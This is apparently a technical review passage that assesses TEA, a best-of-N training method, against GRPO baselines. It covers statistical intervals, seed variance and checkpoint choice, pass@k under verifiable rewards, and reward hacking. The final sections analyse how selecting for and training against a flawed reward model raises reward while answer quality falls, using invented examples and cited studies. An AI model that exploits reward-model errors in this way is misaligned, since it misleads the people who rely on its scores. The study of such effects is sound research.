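In the main experiment, TEA seems to shift the whole curve upward, since its lead stays between 1.48 and 1.71 at every N. The lead is largest for single answers, although TEA was designed for bo128. With the Qwen3-8B reward model, the lead is also roughly constant, but it is small enough that its confidence interval at bo256 just includes zero.

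Another result from the main setting suggests that the gain has little to do with targeting a particular N. Li and colleagues trained TEA with targets of 128, 256 and 512 and tested all three policies at bo512. The leads over GRPO were 1.52 for the target of 128, 0.84 for 256 and 0.46 for 512, although the target of 512 should have given the largest lead if targeting worked as intended. That policy's lead is more tilted toward large N, rising from 0.18 at bo32 to 0.46 at bo512, but it is smaller than the other two at every N they report. A larger target puts more weight on a standard deviation estimated from 16 scores, and Li and colleagues suggest that the added noise outweighs the benefit of matching the target to the test N.

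TEA works with few samples. With 16 training answers per prompt, four of them in the top quarter, it beat a GRPO policy trained with 16 answers by 0.87 at bo512 (0.52 to 1.21).

On Qwen3-4B, most of TEA's lead over GRPO at large N comes from a difference in spread. The lead grows from 0.80 at bo1 to 3.54 at both bo128 and bo256, so a comparison of mean scores would miss about three-quarters of it. The two curves can't show whether TEA widened the spread or GRPO narrowed it, because that requires the starting model's curve. For the main experiment, Li and colleagues plot a histogram of the starting model's scores pooled across prompts, which shows that TEA raised scores but not how much scores vary among answers to the same prompt.

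### A stronger baseline changes the shape

Most GRPO implementations also divide each credit by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which stops prompts with widely spread scores from dominating the update. Li and colleagues call this version GRPO-Z and use the version without this division as their main baseline.

GRPO-Z reaches 13.124 at bo128, which is 0.975 above plain GRPO and accounts for 62% of TEA's lead. It scores higher at every N than all the earlier methods that train for best-of-N, even though it trains only for the mean. An evaluator therefore can't infer a curve's shape from the training objective.

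| N | TEA minus GRPO | TEA minus GRPO-Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 1.51 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 1.49 | 0.61 |
| 32 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 1.54 | 0.57 |
| 128 | 1.57 | 0.59 |
| 256 | 1.48 | 0.54 |

TEA has almost no lead over GRPO-Z on single answers but leads by about 0.6 from bo16 onward. This is much closer to what we would expect from training for the best of many answers. The same pattern appears on the larger set of 500 prompts, where TEA leads by 0.15 at bo1 and 0.64 at bo128, although half of those prompts are the original ones.

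Li and colleagues report no interval for the closer comparison, between TEA and GRPO-Z, but their other intervals limit how uncertain it can be. At bo128, the leads of TEA and GRPO-Z over GRPO have standard errors of about 0.131 and 0.136, so the standard error of the gap between them is at most the sum, 0.267. TEA's lead of 0.594 over GRPO-Z is therefore at least 2.2 standard errors from zero. At bo256 the same calculation gives a minimum of only 1.7 standard errors, so an evaluator would need the per-prompt data to be sure that TEA is ahead.

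The tests on other prompts, reward models and policies compare TEA only with plain GRPO. I would therefore be cautious about the size of the Qwen3-4B gap, since GRPO-Z might close much of it.

### Where the Gaussian formula bends

Reading a curve as one mean and one spread assumes that the scores are Gaussian. An easy check is to divide the rise in the curve by the rise in $c_N$ for each doubling of N, which gives a separate spread for each doubling. If the scores were Gaussian on every prompt, each column below would be constant apart from noise.

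| Step | GRPO | GRPO-Z | TEA | Qwen3-4B, GRPO | Qwen3-4B, TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bo1 to bo2 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| bo2 to bo4 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| bo4 to bo8 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| bo8 to bo16 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| bo16 to bo32 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| bo32 to bo64 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| bo64 to bo128 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
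| bo128 to bo256 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

GRPO's spread falls from 5.9 to about 4.5 and then levels off, so a formula fitted to bo1 and bo2 overestimates GRPO's bo256 by more than two points. The gain from the first doubling of N depends on the whole distribution, including a long tail of bad answers, while later gains depend almost entirely on the good answers, whose scores are closer together.

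The levelling-off supports Li and colleagues' decision to assume a Gaussian shape only for the upper scores, which with TEA's settings means the top half. So does their comparison of those scores with normal quantiles on 500 prompts. Across the starting model and three trained policies, the mean R² was 0.962 to 0.966, and 82% to 86% of prompts had an R² of at least 0.95. The fit was about as good before training as after. On the worst tenth of prompts, however, R² was below about 0.94, which is poor for a line through sorted data.

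The table also shows where in the distribution two policies differ. GRPO-Z has a narrower spread than TEA up to bo8 and about the same spread after that. So TEA's best answers are better than GRPO-Z's by a roughly constant amount, but its single answers are only slightly better on average because TEA still gives more bad answers than GRPO-Z.

On Qwen3-4B, TEA has a wider spread over most of the distribution but not at its extreme upper end. The extra spread is more than a full point up to bo16 but close to zero between bo128 and bo256, where TEA's lead stops growing. A straight extrapolation from small N would have predicted a lead that kept growing. The reward model may have a practical ceiling, or the policy may rarely produce anything better than its best of 128.

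### How a right-or-wrong reward differs

Most evidence on how training changes variety comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics or coding problem and returns 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. With these rewards, the best-of-N value is pass@k, and the shape of the curve has a different meaning than it does with a reward model's scores.

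With a 0/1 reward, the distribution of a prompt's scores depends only on p, the chance that one answer is correct. The prompt's pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$ and the standard deviation of its scores is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so training can't narrow the spread without changing the mean. If training raises p on every prompt, pass@k rises at every k, so the curves from before and after training can cross only if p fell on some prompts. With a reward model's scores, the curves can cross even on a single prompt, because the mean can rise while the spread falls.

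Suppose a starting model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves one of them 60% of the time and never solves the other. Training has raised pass@1 from 10% to 30%. But the trained model's pass@k can never exceed 50%, and the starting model overtakes it at k = 7.

The same logic gives an exact formula for the gap. Let $F_{\text{base}}(u)$ and $F_{\text{RL}}(u)$ be the shares of prompts that each model solves with probability at most u. Then

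$$\text{pass@}k^{\text{RL}}-\text{pass@}k^{\text{base}}=k\int_0^1(1-u)^{k-1}\big[F_{\text{base}}(u)-F_{\text{RL}}(u)\big]\,du.$$

At large $k$, the factor $(1-u)^{k-1}$ is close to zero unless $u$ is small, so the gap depends on the prompts each model almost never solves. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) and *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) use this formula to prove that the pass@k curves cannot cross more often than the two functions $F$ do.

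A 0/1 reward also saturates. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a problem with p = 1/8 has a pass@256 within about $10^{-15}$ of 1. Making the model more reliable on that problem can't raise the right-hand end of the curve. A reward model's scores have no such fixed maximum, so an easy prompt can keep adding to the best-of-N value at large N.

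### Does training on checkable tasks make the curves cross?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RLVR-trained models with their starting models on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models had higher pass@k at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

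Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model find known solutions more often but doesn't teach it new ones. Lucky guesses didn't seem to explain the starting models' successes, since they checked 25 hard grade-school problems by hand and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. Less random sampling explained only part of why the trained model fell behind. When they raised its temperature until its answers were as random as the starting model's, it improved slightly but stayed behind. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, raised the whole curve instead.

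Liu gives a theoretical reason for such crossings. In his model, a policy chooses among solution strategies that it shares across prompts, and training moves probability from one strategy to another. If each strategy solves some prompts that no other strategy can, any gain in pass@1 must make some prompt harder. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every prompt, moving to it makes no prompt harder. The mathematics helps show when a trade-off is unavoidable, but Liu goes too far in concluding that reinforcement learning can't expand the range of prompts a policy can solve. His model fixes the list of strategies in advance, so it can't represent the discovery of a new one.

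Yang tests whether the published crossings are real by using simultaneous bands on the difference curve. He counts a crossing as established only if the band lies above zero at some k and below zero at a larger one. Of nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, one barely met this standard, and none did after a correction for the number of models tested. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models. The curves visibly crossed for all four, but only one met the standard, and only before the correction.

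Whether the curves crossed depended on the token limit, because an answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000, one starting model ran out on 30.6% of its attempts and its trained version on 12.2%, and their curves didn't cross. The curves visibly crossed at 16,000, but the crossing had statistical support only at 32,000.

Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 new competition problems with the 32,000-token limit. The curves of the two 1.5-billion-parameter models crossed those of their starting models. One model led by 7.6 points at k = 1 and trailed by 2.0 at k = 128, and the other led by 11.4 and trailed by 2.1. Neither 7-billion-parameter model showed an established loss. Training therefore doesn't always produce a crossing, and when it did here, the loss at large k was much smaller than the gain at k = 1.

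### Lost variety, or lost problems?

Yang found that training changed performance on hard problems unevenly, whereas a general loss of variety might be expected to make most of them a little harder. One starting model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. For each of the two small models whose curves crossed, the starting model solved 33 problems at least once that the trained model never solved, while the trained model solved only 11 or 12 that the starting model never solved.

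Yang reports that removing the 33 problems eliminates the crossing. At k = 128 this has to be true, because the removed problems include every problem on which the trained model lost. The trained models' answers to those problems are better evidence. Nearly all the answers ended normally, and more than half repeated the same wrong answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a mechanism in which training reinforces a common wrong approach before a rare correct one has been sampled. With eight samples per prompt, a solution that appears 1% of the time is missing from 92% of groups.

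Training also reduces variety more broadly. Yang trained four copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and another on written solutions. The starting model gave about 18 different final answers per problem, the GRPO copies about 4, and the copy trained on solutions 8.6. On 3,000 new problems, all four GRPO copies fell behind the starting model near k = 200. They were still 10 to 17 problems behind at k = 4,096, though by then every band included zero. The copy trained on solutions was 24 problems ahead, and its band excluded zero.

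Much of the loss may come from training for too long. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, pass@1 on two test sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. An evaluator who looked only at pass@1 would have seen no reason to stop earlier.

A model may also have learned to solve new problems even if its curve falls, because losses on other problems can outweigh the gains. Chen and colleagues found that some problems with no correct answer in 256 attempts became solvable during training, while a larger number went from solved to unsolved. This suggests that the model learned something new, but some of the turnover would happen without any training. Labiad and colleagues selected 1,000 problems that a 32-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts, and the same model solved 19% of them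 in another 128 attempts with no further training. A stronger result from Chen and colleagues is that training only on problems with no correct answer in eight samples raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks.

Other replies attribute the result to the measure or the training. As Yang summarizes them, Wen and colleagues argue that RLVR improves the reasoning behind answers, which pass@k ignores, and the developers of the ProRL model argue that longer training on more varied tasks does expand what a model can solve. But ProRL is one of the two small models whose curves crossed in Yang's test. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard training stalls on the hardest problems because it has no correct attempts to reinforce, so it needs outside structure to reach them. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement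 Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that the result depends on how close the starting model is to solving the task.

Changing the objective can preserve more of the curve. Walder and Karkhanis also compared their eight-attempt training of Gemma 2 9B with a bonus for randomness, a standard remedy for lost variety. With sixteen attempts per problem, the bonus raised the solve rate by only 1.4 percentage points over single-attempt training, compared with 5.8 for eight-attempt training. Labiad and colleagues trained a smaller model to suggest different ideas to the answering model, which they left unchanged. On their 1,000 hard problems, pass@128 rose from 19.0% to 39.2%. These results suggest that trying different approaches helps more than randomly varying the wording.

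## Which uncertainties do the intervals leave out?

The paired interval for TEA's lead over GRPO at bo128, from about 1.3 to 1.8, estimates how much the gap between these two trained models would vary if an evaluator drew 250 new prompts of the same kind and sampled new answers. It doesn't estimate how much the gap would vary if someone trained both models again, which is what a developer choosing a method for the next model wants to know.

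In *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, Tian, Tang and Wu (2026) report paired bootstrap intervals on 945 test examples and add that the intervals "do not measure variation across independent training runs".

### Why more prompts can't replace a second run

Training is random even when the starting model and the data are fixed. The random seed determines the order of the prompts and which answers the policy samples, and small early differences change what the policy learns later.

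Suppose a developer trains both methods S times, pairs the runs, and tests every pair on the same n prompts. The gap for pair s on prompt i is

$$d_{s,i}=\Delta+a_s+b_i+e_{s,i}.$$

Here Δ is the average gap between the two methods, $a_s$ is how far this pair of runs departs from it, and $b_i$ is how far this prompt does. The last term covers everything specific to one pair and one prompt, including the noise from sampling answers. The variance of the average gap is

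$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{S\,n}.$$

More prompts shrink the second and third terms, but only more runs shrink the first. If the gap varies between pairs of runs with a standard deviation $\sigma_a$ of 0.3 points, and between prompts with the 2.1 points implied by the main experiment, then one pair of runs on 250 prompts has a standard error of 0.33. Using 2,500 prompts lowers it only to 0.30, while adding a second pair of runs on the original 250 lowers it to 0.25. For a single pair of runs, the prompt bootstrap would give 0.13 with 250 prompts and 0.04 with 2,500, because it leaves out $\sigma_a$. A single pair gives no way to estimate $\sigma_a$, so the interval would be equally wide whether $\sigma_a$ were zero or a full point.

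### The crossed bootstrap

With several runs per method, an evaluator can resample runs and prompts together. The design is called crossed because every run answers every prompt. For one budget N:

1. Train each method S times, with matching seeds across the methods.
2. Estimate each run's best-of-N value on each prompt and subtract within seeds, which gives a table of gaps with S rows and n columns.
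3. Draw n prompts with replacement.
4. Independently draw S seeds with replacement. Both methods use the same draws.
5. Average the gaps over the drawn rows and columns.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times and take percentiles.

If S is 1, step 4 always draws the same run and the result is the ordinary prompt interval.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use this method to compare reward models trained with and without also matching the average score on each prompt to its average human rating. They trained each version five times, with matched initial weights and data order, and tested all the runs on 1,123 held-out prompts. With the larger of two model sizes, the version with matching selected answers rated 0.118 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. The interval from 2,000 resamples, widened to allow for two comparisons, was 0.072 to 0.160, and the difference was positive for all five seeds. Their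 selection ranks answers to all prompts together, so they had to repeat it inside every resample. Best-of-N doesn't need this step because it selects within each prompt.

Matching seeds probably helps much less than matching prompts. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) provides evidence for this, although it concerns training from scratch. It reports that the final loss of a small language model had a standard deviation of 0.0082 across five runs when both the initial weights and the data order varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Runs that share their initial weights but not their data order therefore end up almost as far apart as runs that share neither, and two different training methods are likely to diverge at least as quickly.

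### How much do repeated runs differ?

Several recent papers report repeated training runs. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) trained summarization models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with several alternatives. *CARE* (2026) trains a chat model with scoring rubrics that change during training, and *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a training stage called FGPO. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adjust an input image instead of the model's weights. Each row below comes from three runs per method and task.

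| Source | Method | Measure | Standard deviation across runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackermann and colleagues | PPO | Win rate, average 62.9% | 2.7 |
| Ackermann and colleagues | RLP-SPG, which retrains the reward model on synthetic labels | Win rate, average 57.1% | 9.7 |
| *CARE* | CARE | Win rate, average 45.0% | 0.0 |
| *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* | FGPO | Accuracy, average 68.0% | 1.0 |
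| *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* | ART, four tasks | Accuracy | 1.7 to 3.1 |
| *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* | ART, ToolMind task | Accuracy, from 68.4% to 83.2% | 7.4 |

Runs typically differ by one to three points, but two rows show far larger differences, which an evaluator could not have predicted from the methods. On ToolMind, the seed changed only the order of the prompts and the answers sampled in training, yet the best run beat the worst by almost 15 points. The perfect agreement in *CARE* is also unreliable, since the paper's main run reached 47%.

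That main run scored higher than all three reruns, and the original FGPO run had the highest accuracy of the three FGPO runs. Chance alone would produce both results about one time in twelve, and the original FGPO run came last on a second measure. This is weak evidence that the original runs were selected for their good results, but such selection is plausible because researchers tend to write papers about runs that went well.

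Variation between seeds also depends on what the evaluator measures. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to reason in Greek, whose accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change to the data or training recipe. The share of answers without the required final line ranged from 3% to 41% across seeds, while the share of reasoning written in Greek stayed at 100%. An evaluator therefore can't use the variation in accuracy between seeds as an estimate of the variation in bo128.

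Papers also use "seed" for different things. Ackermann and colleagues start each run with a new supervised model and new data for the reward model. The FGPO reruns all start from one checkpoint, so they cover much less of the process. In *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), the five "seeds" are five rounds of sampling from the same trained models, with a standard deviation of 1 to 3 points. The paper's bootstrap over test scenarios already includes this variation, because each scenario's result contains its sampling noise, so the paper's warning that the bootstrap omits it is unnecessary. The bootstrap does omit variation between training runs, which repeated sampling can't measure.

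### Would new runs overturn TEA's lead?

Li and colleagues report one run per method in each setting, and none of the figures above are in reward points, but we can still calculate how much variation between runs would undermine their result. A 95% interval around the 1.57-point lead would reach zero if the gap had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points across pairs of runs. For TEA's 0.59-point lead over GRPO-Z, a standard deviation of 0.3 would be enough, even before counting any error from the choice of prompts.

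The paper's results give a hint of how much bo128 varies by chance between training runs. Li and colleagues trained GRPO with 16, 32 and 64 answers per prompt and got bo128 values of 12.13, 12.47 and 12.15. More answers should make the training signal more accurate, so the drop at 64 is plausibly due to chance. If all the differences between these runs are due to chance, the standard deviation is about 0.2 for one run and nearly 0.3 for the gap between two methods. The lead over plain GRPO is much too large for that variation to explain, but the lead over GRPO-Z might not be.

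TEA's lead fell from 1.57 to 0.83 when Li and colleagues changed its target from 128 to 256. By the same rough figure, that drop is nearly three standard deviations, so luck is unlikely to be the whole reason for it. But each target had only one run, and three GRPO runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably. With three normally distributed results, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half the estimate to six times it.

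### What three or five seeds can support

The bootstrap works badly with so few runs. Sampling three runs with replacement gives 27 equally likely resamples, and one of them (3.7%) consists of the lowest run three times. Since this is more than 2.5%, the 95% percentile interval extends from the lowest result to the highest. For normally distributed results, that interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time, because all three runs fall on the same side of the mean a quarter of the time. With five runs, the figure is about 85% by Hesterberg's calculation.

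Ackermann and colleagues plot reward against training samples and KL divergence, rather than N, with 95% bands from a bootstrap over three seeds. If the bands use percentiles, as is usual, they span the range of the three runs. They reflect variation between runs but not the choice of test prompts, which is the reverse of the intervals of Tian and colleagues.

A t interval is safer for so few runs, but it is wide, extending 2.5 standard deviations each way with three runs and 1.2 with five. It is still narrow enough to establish a large effect. The best version of Ackermann and colleagues' method beats PPO by 10.7 points, with a t interval from roughly 6 to 16. But PPO's 5.8-point lead over RLP-SPG could easily be luck, since its interval runs from about −10 to 22.

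Smaller comparisons in the same paper use one seed each. PPO's win rate on the summarization task is 59.6% in one of these experiments and 64.4% in another. A two-stage version of the new method scores 68.6%, against 67.5% for a control that keeps the original reward model and changes only the KL penalty. Three runs of the two-stage version had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so the 1.1-point difference is weak evidence about whether correcting the reward model helped.

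Counting how many pairs of runs favor each method doesn't make up for having few runs. If two methods are equally good, three pairs will all favor the same method 25% of the time, and five pairs will do so 6% of the time. The results of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski are more convincing than five agreeing seeds alone would be, because the differences are also large relative to their spread and recur at a second model size.

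### Choosing the checkpoint

A training run produces a series of checkpoints, and the evaluator has to pick one. Every 25 steps, Li and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of 128 validation prompts and averaged the ten best scores. They kept the checkpoint with the highest average, which was step 100 of 450 for GRPO and step 425 for TEA. They also compared the methods at step 450 on the larger set of 500 prompts.

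| bo128 on 500 prompts | GRPO | TEA | TEA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints chosen on validation prompts | 12.334 | 13.675 | 1.342 |
| Step 450 for both | 12.616 | 13.604 | 0.988 |

Prefix-TEA's lead over GRPO shrinks by about a quarter, mostly because GRPO scores higher at step 450 than at the checkpoint the rule chose. Fresh answers are unlikely to explain this, because the rule had already chosen step 450 for Prefix-TEA, and the two bo128 values for that checkpoint differ by only 0.012.

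One possible reason is that the rule scores checkpoints by the average of the ten best of 32 answers, and the checkpoint with the highest score need not be the best at bo128. For Gaussian scores, that average is about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, which is between bo4 and bo5. The other possible reason is noise, since the rule picks the highest of 18 averages, each from only 128 prompts.

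The first comparison covers complete recipes, in which a developer trains for up to 450 steps and then applies this selection rule. The second compares the methods after equal training. TEA's lead of 1.34 over GRPO in the first comparison is the relevant figure for a developer who would copy the whole recipe, but much of that lead depends on a rule that chose a poor checkpoint for GRPO. The second comparison's 0.99 is the fairer figure for claiming that TEA's training signal is better, although any fixed step may suit one method more than another. TEA's lead changes only from 0.64 to 0.57 over GRPO-Z, whose chosen checkpoint was already step 450.

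Tian and colleagues also report their comparison at two checkpoints. They train a model to reproduce images as drawing code and use 150 development examples to pick a checkpoint. The model's first attempt ran successfully on 145 of those examples at step 100 and on 143 at step 125. On the 945 final examples, step 125 did better, with 93.5% against 92.7% at step 100. Their method beat continued GRPO training by 4.5 points at step 100 and 6.3 points at step 125, so the choice of checkpoint didn't affect the conclusion.

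The ordinary prompt interval holds the chosen checkpoints fixed. To include the variation from checkpoint selection, the evaluator should use the same rule to select a checkpoint for each repeated run before applying the crossed bootstrap.

### Related prompts and reused test sets

The prompt bootstrap assumes that the prompts are independent draws. Exact copies violate this assumption, but they are easy to remove, and Li and colleagues did so before splitting their data. They may also be rare. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found 509 distinct opening prompts among 519 in one validation set, ignoring capitalization and spacing. Prompts that share a template, a source document or an author can also be dependent, and they are harder to spot.

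If prompts come in groups of m, and the gaps within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the average gap is larger by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho .$$

If 250 prompts come in 50 groups of five, and the gaps between the two policies have a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the variance of the mean gap is 3 times what it would be if the prompts were independent. The test set is then worth about 83 independent prompts, and the evaluator should resample whole groups. Prompts from one source may all be difficult without favoring either policy, so shared difficulty does not by itself make the gaps correlated.

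Resampling sources doesn't work when there are only a handful of large ones. Tian and colleagues' 945 final examples come from arXiv, GitHub and a question-and-answer site for TeX users, and resampling three sources is no better than resampling three seeds. Separate results for each source would be more informative.

Reusing a test set makes the results of different experiments dependent, as it does the points on one curve. Li and colleagues use the same 250 prompts when they compare training methods, vary the number of training answers, vary TEA's target, and test other policies and another reward model. Those prompts may favor TEA, whose lead was smaller on the other half of the 500-prompt set.

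Reuse does more harm when researchers also make choices based on the results. With a standard error of 0.13, the best of ten equally good variants could appear to beat the average by up to 0.2 points. To avoid this, Tian and colleagues run their ablations and choose their checkpoint on the development examples, and keep the 945 for the final evaluation. Li and colleagues could do something similar, because their held-out pool has 1,500 prompts beyond the 500 they used.

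### A different kind of prompt

Resampling a test set can't account for prompts that the set lacks. For each of six reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a score threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of a dataset. The same thresholds kept between 26% and 35% of the answers in the other half. On a related dataset with different prompts and answers, they kept between 46% and 60% for five of the six models. Resampling the first dataset would have given a spread of a few points and missed this shift, which was several times larger.

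The HH-helpful experiment only partly tests this for TEA. Li and colleagues trained new policies on about 121,000 HH-helpful prompts before testing on that dataset, so the experiment shows that the method works on a second dataset, but not whether the policies trained on UltraFeedback would keep their lead on unfamiliar prompts.

An evaluator who knows what mix of prompts users will send can reweight the test prompts to match. If a policy leads by 2 points on writing prompts and 0.5 on mathematics prompts, its average lead is 1.4 points on a test set with 60% writing and 40% mathematics, but 0.8 in a product with 20% writing and 80% mathematics. Reweighting can't account for a category that has no test prompts.

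Another approach is to resample whole benchmarks, which comes closer to testing whether a gain would appear on a new task. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this when comparing its training method with a GRPO baseline on 31 benchmarks in three families. Its bootstrap intervals exclude zero for every family and model size. But the video family has only five benchmarks, two of which seem to be versions of the same one. For the two smaller models, the gains on all five are positive, so every resample has a positive average and a percentile interval could not have included zero.

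## Does a higher reward curve mean better answers?

Because the same reward model selects and scores the answers, the expected curve can't fall as N grows, even if the answers get worse. Suppose a broken reward model ignores the answer and returns a random draw from a standard normal distribution. Its expected curve would rise from 0 at bo1 to 2.83 at bo256, much like a working model's curve, but the selected answers would be no better than ones picked at random.

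### Splitting the score into quality and error

Put true quality on the same scale as the reward and write

$$R = Q + E,$$

where Q is the quality of an answer and E is the reward model's error on it. An answer can win because Q is high or because E is high, so a winner's score usually overstates its quality. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item and overpays.

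If reward and quality are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the highest-reward answer of N has an expected reward $c_N$ standard deviations above the mean, by the Gaussian formula, and an expected quality $\rho\,c_N$ standard deviations above it. With a correlation of 0.5, choosing the highest-reward answer of 256 gains 2.83 standard deviations of reward and 1.41 of quality on average.

The difference is larger in points. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error is independent of it, a correlation of 0.5 means that the reward has a standard deviation of 2. The reward then rises by 5.66 points, of which 1.41 are quality and 4.25 are error. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the general rule that quality and error share the rise in proportion to their variances. Under these assumptions, the curve exaggerates the improvement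 by a factor of four, but quality keeps rising. Quality fell in their experiments, so they conclude that real errors must break these assumptions.

### When quality stalls or falls

Selection looks only at the reward, so what matters is how good the answers are at each level of reward. Let q(u) be the average quality of answers at percentile u of the rewards for their own prompt. If there are no ties, the expected quality of the selected answer is

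$$Q_N=\int_0^1 N\,u^{N-1}\,q(u)\,du .$$

As N grows, the weight $N u^{N-1}$ moves toward the top percentiles. If q rises all the way to the top, increasing N always improves the expected quality of the selected answer. If the highest-scoring answers are worse than those just below them, expected quality must eventually fall as N grows, even if the reward model ranks the bottom 99% of answers perfectly.

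Heavy-tailed errors in the reward can make answer quality fall as n grows, even when the errors are independent of quality. Suppose quality almost never exceeds its mean by 5 points, but the error occasionally reaches 20. A very high reward then mostly indicates a large error, and the average quality of such answers is close to the average for all answers. As n increases, the quality of the selected answer rises at first and then falls back toward its best-of-1 level.

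Systematic errors can do more harm. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on comparisons where the longer answer is better. The model learns to prefer length without limit, and heavy selection then yields answers longer than any in the training data. They consider such errors, which occur outside the range of the training data, the main reason quality fell in their experiments.

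In an invented example, 99% of answers have a reward equal to their quality, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 1% contain a trick that always gives a reward of 10, and their quality is −1. The expected reward rises from 0.10 at bo1 to 9.45 at bo256. Expected quality rises to about 1.36 at bo16, then falls to −0.71 at bo256, where 92% of the selected answers contain the trick.

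Khalaf and colleagues call the point after which quality declines the hacking threshold. They list four possible shapes for the quality curve: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and decline from the start. By the formula above, the quality curve can't change direction more often than q does, so these are the only possible shapes if average quality changes direction at most once as the reward rises. Their theorem is too broad because it rules out other shapes for any bounded measure of quality. For example, suppose an answer is good if its reward falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and bad otherwise. The share of selected answers that are good is 40% at bo1, 61% at bo3, 5% at bo50 and 63% at bo1000, so the curve changes direction twice.

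### Training against the same reward model

Li and colleagues compute their best-of-N curves with the same reward model they used to train TEA and GRPO. Training has already made answers whose scores are much too high more common, and best-of-N selection then favors those answers again.

The standard training objective has a known optimum, which multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward:

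$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Real training only approximates it. With β = 5, the policy in the example would use the trick in 6.8% of its answers instead of 1%, and the average quality of its ordinary answers would rise by 0.2.

| N | Reward before training | Reward after | Quality before training | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.87 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
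| 4 | 1.38 | 3.39 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 2.99 | 7.40 | 1.36 | −0.04 |
| 64 | 5.98 | 9.92 | 0.76 | −0.96 |
| 256 | 9.45 | 10.00 | −0.71 | −1.00 |

The trained policy has higher reward than the baseline at every N. Its single answers are also slightly better, so checking quality only at bo1 would suggest that training helped. But its quality peaks near bo4, at half the height of the baseline's peak near bo16, and is lower than the baseline's from bo4 onward.

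Training is less harmful if reward and quality are jointly normal, because each reward point gained through training then raises quality as much as a point gained through selection. Which case applies depends on the highest-scoring answers, and TEA gives those most of its credit. This is a reason to check the quality of TEA's answers more carefully than GRPO's, but not evidence that they are worse.

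### Two policies with the same curve

Suppose the quality of policy A's answers to each prompt follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores them without error. Policy B's answers all have a quality of 0, but the reward model's errors on them follow the same standard normal distribution. The two policies then have identical reward curves, but the answers selected at bo256 have an average quality of 2.83 for A and 0 for B.

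Suppose the reward model's error adds one more point to the reward of every answer from B. B then leads by a point of reward at every N, and with enough prompts the paired intervals and the simultaneous band all exclude zero. But A's answers are still better by 2.83 points at bo256. More data wouldn't reveal this, because the same rewards could also occur if B's answers were better.

### Measuring the fall with a stand-in for people

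Human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers, then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

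$$G_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad G_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

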